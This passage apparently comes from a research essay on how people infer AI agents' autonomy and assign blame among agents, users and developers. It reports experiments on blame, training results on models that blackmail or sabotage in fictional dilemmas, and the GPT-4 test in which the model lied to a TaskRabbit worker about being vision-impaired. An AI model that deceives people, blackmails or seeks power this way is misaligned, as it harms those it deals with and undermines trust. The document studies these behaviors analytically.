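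Whether the speaker had chosen the position made no significant difference to how closely these ratings followed the speech, or to participants' confidence. It did affect how they felt about the robot. On scales that included likability, competence and trustworthiness, they gave it an average of 3.9 when it had supposedly chosen to oppose legalization and 4.7 when it had been assigned that position. They had evidently noticed the assignment, but used it only in deciding how they felt about the robot. Ratings of the person on these scales showed no such difference.

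Edwards and Edwards doubt that "error" is the right word for this. A person can argue for a position they don't privately hold, but Pepper has no private opinions. Participants may have taken the robot's "belief" to mean its programming. In that sense, a robot programmed to oppose legalization does oppose it, and knowing that the position was assigned only confirms this. On this reading, participants fully accounted for human control, and the results only look like extreme correspondence bias.

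The other results fit this reading fairly well. It would explain the extra confidence, and why people judged a robot less harshly when it was carrying out an assignment. It would also explain the otherwise odd finding that participants judged the robot more firmly opposed to legalization when it had to give the unpopular speech than when it had chosen to. But it is strange to be told that a programmed robot chose its speech, and participants who didn't believe this would have treated the two conditions alike, whatever they meant by belief.

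Asking people what Pepper would say after it was reprogrammed would help to settle whether they credited the robot with a conviction, since only those who did should expect its view to last. This test is similar to deleting an agent's persona file. Remarks about agents can be ambiguous in the same way. "That bot hates people" could describe the model's character or just mean that somebody wrote it a hateful persona.

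### When people know about the controller

In Gary's doctoral dissertation, *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness* (2014), people made a large allowance for human control once they knew about it. In one experiment, 80 adults watched a four-minute video of Robovie, a humanoid robot, helping a man design a Zen rock garden. They also saw a photograph of a hidden room where an experimenter had been sitting. Half read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact on its own while the experimenter only monitored the recording, and the other half read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact.

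Participants rated how capable Robovie was of thinking, remembering, planning and other mental tasks, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 2.95 among those who believed Robovie ran itself and 1.38 among those who believed the experimenter controlled it, although both groups had watched the same video. The first group also gave Robovie more credit for the design ideas than the second group did (3.05 versus 1.33) and gave the hidden experimenter less (0.88 versus 4.05).

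A follow-up, with 303 people in the analysis, varied which of the three behaviors the experimenter controlled. Average agency ratings ranged from about 2.3 to 2.6 when Robovie produced its own speech and from 1.4 to 1.9 when the experimenter supplied it. Control over movement or gaze had no significant effect on the ratings. A language model usually composes its own sentences, even when a person has decided what they should say, so if people judge software in the same way, a prompted agent will keep much of its apparent agency however strict its instructions are.

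This may be part of why assignments have so little effect in other experiments. A remote-controlled robot contributes nothing of its own, but a person assigned to give a speech may still have chosen the words. Gary also made the control hard to ignore by having participants answer questions about who controlled what, and the follow-up left out people who answered incorrectly. Few people who come across an agent's post get that much help recognizing who controls the agent.

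However, the agency ratings don't prove that anybody overcame a bias. They concern what Robovie can do in general, and people who read that a robot can hold a conversation unaided have good reason to rate it as capable. The shift in credit is stronger evidence because it concerns who contributed to this particular garden.

### When the inference is reasonable

These experiments raise the question of how much an observer should infer from behavior under pressure. Jones and Harris assumed that a rational reader would learn very little about a writer's views from an assigned essay. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, reply that this would be right only if assignments determined what people write, but assignments don't always do so. When a researcher told students to write in favor of a controversial school policy, only about two thirds complied.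 A writer who loathed Castro might have refused to defend him, so a completed defense is some evidence that the writer doesn't loathe him.

Walker and colleagues express this in a formula. If *a* is the probability that somebody performs an act, then

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*

where *s* is the push from the situation and *d* is the push from the person's disposition. The left side is the log-odds of acting. Positive numbers favor the act, negative numbers work against it, and a total of zero means even odds. Suppose that 73% of museum visitors would donate unobserved, which corresponds to *d* = 1. If 92% donate while an attendant watches, the attendant's presence has a strength of about *s* = 1.5.

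An observer who knows *s* and sees the act can infer *d* with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible disposition by how common it is and how likely it makes the act. Walker and colleagues applied this to the Castro essays. They assumed that opinions of Castro vary widely and that an assignment has a strength of 2, enough to make 88% of neutral writers comply. Their ideal observer's judgments followed the same pattern as the students'. The gap between the opinions attributed to pro-Castro and anti-Castro writers was large when the writers chose their side and smaller when the side was assigned. The gap for assigned essays would nearly disappear only if more than 98% of neutral writers complied.

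The formula also explains a finding that a simple bias toward character cannot. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, readers who already knew that a writer held the opinion in the essay still inferred that the situation had pushed the writer toward it. If neither disposition nor situation fully determines behavior, observers who see the behavior have reason to raise their estimate of whichever one they don't know.

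But a match of this kind doesn't show that people reason well. Walker and colleagues assumed plausible strengths for the assignments rather than measuring them. They concede that a formally rational observer who underestimated the force of every situation would in effect show the same bias. The experiment with Pepper also fits their account poorly, because an assignment should weaken the inference but made no significant difference there. The formula does, however, suggest another explanation for the gap between person and robot. Before the speech began, participants had good reason to think that an American graduate student favored legalization, but no comparable reason to think the robot did.

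### The manifesto in numbers

For an agent, *s* can stand for the prompt and *d* for the model's own disposition. In the example of the hostile manifesto on Moltbook, suppose that 10% of the agents there have a rebellious disposition, with *d* = 1 for those agents and *d* = −3 for the rest. These numbers are only meant to illustrate how much depends on the prompt.

With no relevant prompt, *s* is 0, and the chance of posting a manifesto is 73% for a rebellious agent and 5% for an ordinary one. Among 1,000 agents, 73 of the 100 rebellious ones and about 43 of the 900 ordinary ones would post. Rebellious agents would therefore write 73 of the 116 manifestos, or 63%, so a reader who sees one has good reason to suspect that its author is rebellious.

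Now suppose every operator orders a manifesto in terms that agents hardly ever refuse, so *s* is 6. Almost all the rebellious agents post one, but so do about 857 of the 900 ordinary ones. The chance that an agent that posted a manifesto is rebellious is about 10%, the same as before anybody posted.

| What the prompt asks for | *s* | Rebellious agents that post | Ordinary agents that post | Chance that the author is rebellious |
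|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | −3 | 12% | 0.2% | 84% |
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 73% | 5% | 63% |
| A manifesto, which most agents refuse | 2 | 95% | 27% | 28% |
| A manifesto, which few agents refuse | 6 | 99.9% | 95% | 10% |
| Unknown, with even odds of nothing relevant or a strong order | 0 or 6 | 87% | 50% | 16% |

The bottom row is closest to the position of a real reader, who can't see the prompt. If the reader thinks there is an even chance of a strong order, the probability of a rebellious author is 16%. A reader who never thinks of the prompt will put it at 63% after seeing the same post. Even a one-in-ten chance of a hidden order lowers the probability to 38%.

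Obedience can also be evidence of an agent's disposition. An agent that complies with a request most agents refuse is nearly three times as likely as the average agent to be rebellious. "It was only following its prompt" is therefore a weak defense of a model that helps with something its competitors refuse. A manifesto from an agent told to be courteous is even stronger evidence, because something must have outweighed the prompt.

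How well an agent carries out an order is also evidence of its disposition. When Jones and Harris's debaters were told to defend Castro but gave arguments on both sides, readers took them to be against him. An agent that is told to write a hostile manifesto and produces a lukewarm, heavily qualified page has given some evidence of a mild disposition, even though it technically obeyed.

Observers can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if their estimate of *s* is wrong. Walker and colleagues' figure of 2 is reasonable for a teacher's assignment, because students sometimes refuse. A reader who applied it to an order that agents hardly ever refuse would put the chance of a rebellious author at 28% when it should be 10%. People learn how much an instruction explains mostly from watching other people, so their estimate may be badly wrong for a model that complies far more or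 far less often than a student would.

The table covers an agent's character, not its autonomy. If somebody ordered the manifesto, a person set its goal, even if the model would have written one anyway. If the chance of a strong order was 50% beforehand, it rises to 89% once the manifesto appears, because ordinary agents seldom write manifestos unasked. A reader could therefore be right that an agent is rebellious but wrong that this post was its own idea.

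### Do models have dispositions to infer?

The formula assumes a stable *d*. People's attitudes change slowly enough that an essay can be evidence of how its author will vote. But a language model can play a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in the next, so it may not have a stable *d*.

Developers try to keep some of a model's values and behavior the same across situations. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests how far several kinds of character training carry over to new situations. The experiments mainly used older Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging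 research or framing somebody for a crime.

The most direct method, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Direct training of this kind improved scores on the dilemmas but not on separate, broader audits. Someone who saw only the dilemma scores would have overestimated the model's character.

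Other training carried over much further. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI in these examples had no tempting action to take, the trained model matched the best result on the dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories didn't target blackmail. The benefits of training on constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

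This is good evidence that models have dispositions in the sense the formula needs. The dilemmas stayed the same and the training changed, so the drop in blackmail must have come from the model. The prompt alone therefore can't explain an agent's behavior. In log-odds, the drop from 65% to 19% is a shift of about 2 in *d*, as large as the push that Walker and colleagues assumed for an essay assignment.

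The dispositions were also less stable than a person's character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then falls back on what it learned about AIs in general, much of it from science fiction. Telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals also increased misbehavior. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

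The name's effect matters for agents because operators usually give them a new name and persona. A model that behaves well as Claude could behave worse under another name, so tests under its own name may make it look safer than it is. Also, a hostile post by a renamed agent is weak evidence of how the same model acts elsewhere. These results come from one company's models and a limited set of scenarios, and newer models may keep their own character better.

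Even the training examples may not show what a model is like. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had described. The difference appears in situations the examples didn't cover, so an observer has to see a model in unfamiliar settings, under more than one prompt, before drawing conclusions about its character.

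## How perceived autonomy divides blame between system, user and developer

Inferring an agent's character and assigning blame for its actions are separate judgments, and people may neglect the prompt in one but rely on it in the other. Experiments on blame mostly use vignettes, short written stories about a harm, and ask participants to rate how much blame each party deserves. Because researchers write the stories, they can specify exactly what a person asked for and what the system worked out alone.

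### A hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five such experiments using their three levels of autonomy, which depend on whether a person or the system picks the goal and the means. Every story involves the hacking of hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. In the first experiment, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI assistant to "generate money quickly", and the assistant decides by itself to hack the bank. Fifty people rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and Brown at 42. They also blamed the AI more (78 against 45) and thought it better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38). Their written explanations mentioned intent and foresight most often, followed by the AI's autonomy and its violation of a norm.

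The second experiment, with about 160 people, changed what Brown asked for. In the low-autonomy version, he told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In the medium version, he asked only for money, as before. In the high version, he only told the AI about his political plans and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence.

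When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated him as more of a cause (82) than the AI that carried it out (62). When he asked only for money, they rated him at 50.9 and the AI at 79.5. The ratings changed little when the AI also chose the goal (48 for Brown and 78 for the AI).

People do take the prompt into account when it is spelled out for them. Ordering the hack, rather than just asking for money, raised Brown's blame from 50 to 87 and cut the AI's from 74 to 47. But participants barely distinguished between an AI that chooses its means and one that also chooses its ends, a difference that matters a great deal for judging risk. An AI that picks a criminal way to reach someone else's goal might be fixed by restricting its methods, whereas one that seeks power for itself could be dangerous whatever people ask it to do.

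With a little over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points. The medium version also told readers that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Wording alone can shift responsibility, so these readers may have already given the AI about as much responsibility as they ever would. A plainer story that reported only the request and the hack would show how much autonomy people see when nobody points it out.

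Responses to the high version also hint at underattribution. Participants rated Brown's blame at 49, although he had only talked about his plans. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people assume humans keep ultimate control over AI, even when a story gives them little reason to.

### Reversing the roles

In the third experiment, with 160 people, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants rated his causal role at 84 and the AI's at 56. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose the crime himself, they rated his role at 93 and the AI's at 27.

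Comparing these results with the second experiment shows that participants judged a person more harshly than an AI in every matching role. A person who obeyed an order to hack the bank got a blame rating of 87, and an AI that obeyed the same order got 47. A person who vaguely asked for money got a causal rating of 51, and an AI that did so got 27. Participants blamed the AI in the original story because it had chosen the crime. Its high ratings there therefore don't show that people are especially eager to blame machines.

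Carro and Lagnado attribute the gap in blame to perceived autonomy. A person can refuse an order, so obeying it suggests that the person shares its aim, whereas an AI's obedience looks more like compulsion. But treating obedience as compulsion excuses an AI too much when most other models would refuse the same order.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth experiment, also with 160 people, added the company that built the AI. In one version, Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat competitors despite finding in testing that it could help attack banks. Participants rated Brown 86 as a cause, the developer 78 and the AI 54. In the other version, Brown asked only for money, and the developer had skipped safety tests that might have caught the problem. Participants rated the developer 82, the AI 73 and Brown 38.

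The fifth experiment left out the developer and described the AI as two parts, a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When Brown asked only for money, his causal rating was 25.0, about half his rating in the second experiment. When he ordered the hack, the two-part description made little difference.

The table shows the ratings from every version in which Brown asked the AI only for money.

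| Version of the story | Brown as cause | Blame for Brown | AI as cause | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 42 | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| Second, with Brown's campaign plans | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| Fourth, with a negligent developer | 38 | 36 | 73 | 68 |
| Fifth, with the AI in two parts | 25 | 28 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

Comparing the fourth and fifth experiments with the second, Carro and Lagnado find that adding the developer cut Brown's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's hardly changed. They conclude that a new human in the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a direct test found no reliable difference between Brown's fall and the AI's. The later stories also left out Brown's political campaign, which may have made him look worse in the second experiment.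 Compared with the first experiment, which didn't mention the campaign either, his causal rating fell by only 4 points. But the developer story also gave him a new fault, leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, which could have hidden a larger fall.

The effect of splitting the AI is better supported. Brown's causal rating was 17 points lower than in the first experiment, and his blame rating fell by about as much. Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they didn't have to lower his rating when the story named an extra component. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts they read about. If so, an incident report that lists a model, a memory, a scheduler and a set of tools could make the person who started the agent seem less responsible, without adding anything about what that person did.

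Participants also rated the tool as a greater cause than the model. For a typical agent this ranking should be reversed, because the model chooses each action and the surrounding software carries it out. Participants may have judged by which part was closer to the theft, or by the story's wording, which described the tool's actions, but not the model's, as autonomous.

### Dividing a hundred percent

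Joo (2024), in *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine*, first asked 180 people to read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas, and to divide responsibility for each incident between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received only 8% on average, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and gave the company a smaller one.

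A second experiment tested whether seeing a mind in the AI causes the extra blame. For some of the 163 participants, Joo gave the AI a name and a personality. For example, a system that allocated vaccines was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and liked hiking. This time participants rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. The personality raised the AI's rating from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating rose slightly rather than falling, from 5.6 to 6.0, but the rise was not statistically significant.

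The third experiment again measured blame in percentages. Its 101 participants judged a case in which an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was named Tony and described as liking to play guitar, its share of the blame rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

The company's blame therefore fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. This matters for any claim that companies can use an AI as a scapegoat, because a larger share for one party has to come from another. Suppose someone rates blame on separate 7-point scales, giving a company 6 and its AI 1. The company's share of the total is 86%. If the person then learns something that raises the AI's rating to 3, the company's share drops to 67%, even though its own rating is still 6.

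Evidence of scapegoating must show that people blame the company less when the AI seems more like a person. Separate ratings can show this, but Joo's did not, although the company's rating had plenty of room to fall. Joo therefore recommends caution. The bank story is better evidence that naming another machine component can reduce the blame a person receives, because the user's blame rating fell when blame was rated on separate scales.

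Percentages can still show whose share of the blame falls when the AI's rises. In the third experiment, the company's share fell. The programmer's could have fallen instead, but it rose by about 3 points on average. This evidence is weak, because the results for the AI and the company only just passed Joo's one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Neither would have met the usual standard on a two-tailed test. The description of Tony also mentioned an ability to "make intentional decisions", so participants may have responded to that statement about autonomy and not to the guitar.

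A fixed total is the right measure for some decisions, such as a jury's division of damages between several parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated that situation with 199 American mock jurors, who each read two stories and divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system, and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One juror assigned 65% to an AI that had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another argued that an AI can delete files only if the company's settings let it. The two jurors disagreed mainly about how independent the AI was.

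The researchers then explained that software can't bear legal fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the juror moved at least some of the AI's share to the user or the victim. This suggests that in those cases the juror hadn't seen the AI's fault as really the company's, since all of it would then have gone to the company.

When jurors can no longer blame the AI, the other parties' shares rise partly through rescaling. If a juror assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, removing the AI and keeping the others in proportion gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. Even after allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found that blame had shifted toward the user or the victim in 26 of 95 cases. Blame placed on an AI is therefore not always a substitute for blaming its maker. When blame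 shifts to the victim, it can reduce their compensation, since courts in many places lower the award by the victim's share of the fault.

Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI in the story. The correlations were about 0.1, compared with nearly 0.4 in Joo's first study, perhaps because Joo asked about the particular AI that caused the harm.

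### When nobody knows who decided

Readers of the bank stories are told who made each decision, but people judging real incidents often don't know. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people that deliberately left out who made the mistake. In the story, two employees, or an employee and an AI system, handle loan applications at a bank as a team, and an audit finds the team responsible for a mistake.

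Participants divided responsibility between the employee and the partner on a slider, where 100 meant that all of it belonged to the employee. In one experiment, they put the employee at 51 to 54 when the partner was human and at about 65 when the partner was an AI. The result was similar whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely misnumbered some files. Participants who imagined being the employee also accepted a larger share when the partner was an AI. In one of these experiments, they put themselves at 59 with an AI partner and 48 with a human colleague.

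Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human partner, and this accounted for a little under half of the effect. They also saw less of a mind in it, but that didn't help explain how they divided responsibility. A firm's employees may therefore take the blame for an AI's mistakes simply because people assume the human was in charge, which is underattribution if the AI actually made the decision.

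These results are consistent with the bank experiments if people assume that a workplace AI is under human control until they read a story in which it decides for itself. The assumption may be weaker on Moltbook, where no human partner is visible.

However, a slider between two parties also divides a fixed total of blame. If a participant thought the employee equally responsible in both versions but found software a less suitable target for blame than a colleague, the slider would still move toward the employee. So the experiments show that people give an AI partner a smaller share of the blame than a human colleague, but they can't show that working with an AI makes anyone seem more guilty.

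People also differ in whether they think about the humans behind a system. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), about 41% of participants mentioned the developer or the user when they explained how much they blamed an AI. These participants blamed the AI less and its user slightly more than the others did. This fits the idea that people often overlook human control unless something brings it to mind. But participants chose what to mention, and some may have looked for a human to mention because they had already decided that the machine wasn't to blame.

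### Tools, broken norms and shared mistakes

Someone who calls a system a tool may still hold it responsible. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested this with 746 people and a story about a driver whose AI assistant can only give warnings. Participants said throughout that the assistant was a tool. They rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible, and the assistant 47 points more responsible, if the assistant had been active rather than inactive. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated an active assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one, so they were readier to give it credit than blame. It made no difference whether the warning came as speech or as a vibration in the steering wheel.

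Longin and colleagues then gave 194 other people the same crash story, but replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. When the device was active, participants held it no more responsible. They rated the driver's responsibility 17 points lower, but this difference was not reliable in the main statistical test. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the label "AI" leads people to hold a device responsible. They are weaker evidence that only an AI makes people hold the driver less responsible, because the drops are fairly close (28 points with the AI and 17 with the ordinary device) and the second study was much smaller.

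These results make it harder to tell who is underestimating an agent. A manager who insists that the company's agent is "just a tool" may still blame it when something goes wrong, so researchers need to look at how people assign responsibility as well as what they call the system.

Other research suggests that blame depends more on who broke a norm than on who is a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, asked 628 people about situations in driving, medicine and the military where a person and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants put more blame on whichever had violated a norm, and the effect was about the same for both. In their third study, more blame for one party went with less blame for the other.

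This seems to conflict with the role-swap experiment, where people excused an AI for something they condemned in a person. The results may differ because Meier and colleagues described two parties acting independently, whereas in the bank story one party instructed the other. People may hold a machine to human standards once they accept that it acts for itself, but make allowances when they think it is following orders.

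*Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which almost 5,000 people considered accidents where a human and an automated car shared the driving and both made mistakes. Participants blamed the human more. Perhaps they expected the human to supervise the car, as many people seem to expect of an employee who works with an AI.

People who blame humans and machines equally may still assign them different responsibilities. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments, each with 200 people, about advice on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed human and AI advisers to a similar degree for the same task, but gave the humans more responsibility for the present and the future. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people likewise placed the greatest obligations on the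 user, then on the developer, and the least on the AI. Someone can therefore blame an agent for a hostile post and still expect its operator to prevent similar posts.

### Limits of stories and online samples

All of these results come from people's responses to invented or adapted stories, and most of the participants volunteered online for a small payment. Carro and Lagnado recruited only in Britain and the United States. Joo warns that online volunteers tend to be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Nyilasy and colleagues covered a single industry and did not register their plans in advance, which makes it harder to check whether they adjusted the analysis after seeing the data.

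The stories also usually state as fact who set the goal and who chose the means, so they test how people use information about autonomy, not whether they can detect it. Blame has no agreed correct answer either, so a rating of 74 for an AI that chose to rob a bank can't be called an error the way seeing a walker in random dots can.

Participants have nothing to lose, which may affect their answers most when they judge themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people accepted extra responsibility for a mistake at an imaginary bank, but Joo cites research in which people tended to blame an AI when this served their own interests. Volunteers in the first bank experiment earned 75 pence whatever they answered, whereas an operator facing a lawsuit would have a strong reason to say that the agent had acted alone.

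## How companies, reporters and lawmakers describe agents

People in the bank experiments read stories that used the word "autonomously" to describe the AI's decision. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn what an agent did from a company statement, a news report or an official document. The writer can make the agent or the company the subject of the sentence, or leave out whoever gave the instructions.

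### Who gets the verb

Writers in English can easily shift blame by changing the grammar of a sentence. Fausey and Boroditsky had people read one of two accounts of a Mrs. Smith reaching for a napkin. In one, she "toppled the candle" and set the tablecloth alight. In the other, "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth caught fire. Readers of the first version blamed her more and thought she owed more money.

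Technology companies regularly make the product the grammatical subject when they describe what it does. Google wrote that its Gemini model "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, it described a fault the same way, warning that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, collected these examples and tested whether such wording changes whom people hold responsible.

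Researchers wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to the hospital, and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, a company had designed Dr. A.I. to give advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story.

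On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 on average in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. Individual ratings varied widely, with 16 students giving the AI the lowest possible rating and 11 the highest. Petersen and Almor then fitted a model that let the effect of wording vary with students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, and those with more experience did not (p = 0.032). If wording had no such effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 3% of the time.

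That is too little to support a general claim about language and blame. The researchers compared several models before settling on this one, and they had few experienced students to compare, because half rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. The two versions also differ in more than grammar. "Tried" and "knew" describe a mind, so the students may have responded to those words rather than to which noun was the subject. Experience mattered far more than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students rated the AI's responsibility at about 60, and the most experienced quarter rated it at 34.

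The result for the company is even less certain. Petersen and Almor conclude that agent wording leads everyone, including experienced people, to hold the company less responsible. But the company's average responsibility rating was higher with agent wording (72) than with instrument wording (69). Their conclusion rests on a model in which the effect of wording changes with experience. In such a model, the estimate for wording alone normally applies only to people at one level of experience.

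*Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen's 2025 doctoral dissertation, reports further experiments, some of which tracked readers' eye movements. Agent wording made readers see the AI as more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. It also made verbs that normally go with living things easier to process when an AI was the subject. Petersen found the risk greatest for readers who already tended to anthropomorphize, but in the Dr. A.I. study that tendency did not help predict the ratings.

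A much larger experiment found almost no effect from humanlike wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, edited to make the systems sound more or less human. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The analysis covered the 815 people who passed a reading test. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and several other topics.

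Hou and colleagues compared the answers using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The combined data for both technologies favored no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including the developer's responsibility, the AI's responsibility and loss of control. The articles about catastrophe, however, lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing.

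There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on loss of control. First, it was inconclusive for articles about language models alone, as was the result on the AI's own responsibility. Second, the measure may have been too crude to register a change, because participants answered different questions on this topic before and after reading. Even the catastrophe articles produced no clear change in fears of losing control, a standard theme of such warnings.

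On this evidence, a humanlike verb in a single article probably has little effect on most readers. But the articles were general explainers, so their readers didn't have to work out who decided on a particular act. Readers of an incident report do, and its writer can use neutral verbs but still leave out the prompt.

### What the news says

Estimates of how common humanlike language is in AI coverage depend on what researchers count, though people who complain about it tend to assume it is everywhere.

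Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built an automatic measure. They take a sentence about, say, an algorithm, blank out the word "algorithm", and have a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

*A* = log(*P*(human) / *P*(nonhuman))

where *P*(human) is the total probability of pronouns like "he" and "she" and *P*(nonhuman) that of pronouns like "it". At zero the two are equally likely. In one random sample of sentences the average score was −3.28, which makes a nonhuman pronoun about 27 times as likely as a human one, so ordinary technical writing is not very humanlike.

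The researchers scored how humanlike the language was in about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts and in 13,719 news headlines about such papers. The headlines were more humanlike than the abstracts in all ten of the largest research fields. Verbs typical of the most humanlike headlines included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". The language of the abstracts had become more humanlike over 15 years, while the headlines showed no significant trend.

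For *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. Of the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, 742 (45.5%) presented the technology as an agent. Only 144 (8.8%) used words that attributed thought to it, and they found none that attributed feelings. The use of mental language varied by outlet but not by region. Some writers used it to criticize the companies, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6% of the sentences that had a language model as their subject explicitly denied its agency.

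*Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that news writing uncommonly pairs "AI" or "ChatGPT" with mental verbs such as "knows" and "needs". The researchers searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They had expected humanlike language to be widespread but found "the exact opposite", according to co-author Jeanine Aune. Many of the pairings they did find weren't humanlike in context, in the way that a sentence like "AI needs more electricity" doesn't ascribe a wish to AI.

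The habit may still be growing in one respect. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became much more common after ChatGPT's release.

Mental language is fairly rare in the news, while agent language is common. Only agent language has much to do with autonomy, and it isn't necessarily wrong. For example, "the agent deleted the files" may be an accurate account of what happened. None of these studies compared articles with the prompts behind the events, so we can't use them to work out how often reporters credited a system with a person's decision. The headlines and the 18,032 articles also date from 2024 or earlier, before agents became a regular subject of news.

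The Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, has tried to discourage reporters from describing AI in human terms. The agency's announcement *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) advises against attributing human characteristics to AI systems or giving them gendered pronouns. The 2026 edition added an entry for "AI agent", which describes systems "designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution" and tells reporters to explain the specific use (Roush, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, 2026). In September 2026 the agency warned again that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the agency says reporters should explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and who could be affected.

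That list leaves out the person who told the system what to do. A reporter could follow the whole list in a story about a hostile Moltbook post and never ask whether someone had ordered the post.

### The model that hired a worker

A famous story from 2023 shows how a prompt can be left out of an account before it reaches reporters. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment,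 and the worker solved the puzzle.

Vice reported in a headline that GPT-4 had "hired" an unwitting worker by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. Many people took this to mean that a chatbot had thought of recruiting a human and had found one by itself.

The testers' notes describe a less autonomous model. To test whether it could acquire resources and avoid being shut down, they instructed it to pursue aims of that kind. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and because the model couldn't browse the web, a researcher also operated the site for it. People started the run and could have stopped it at any message by not passing that message on. OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources on its own.

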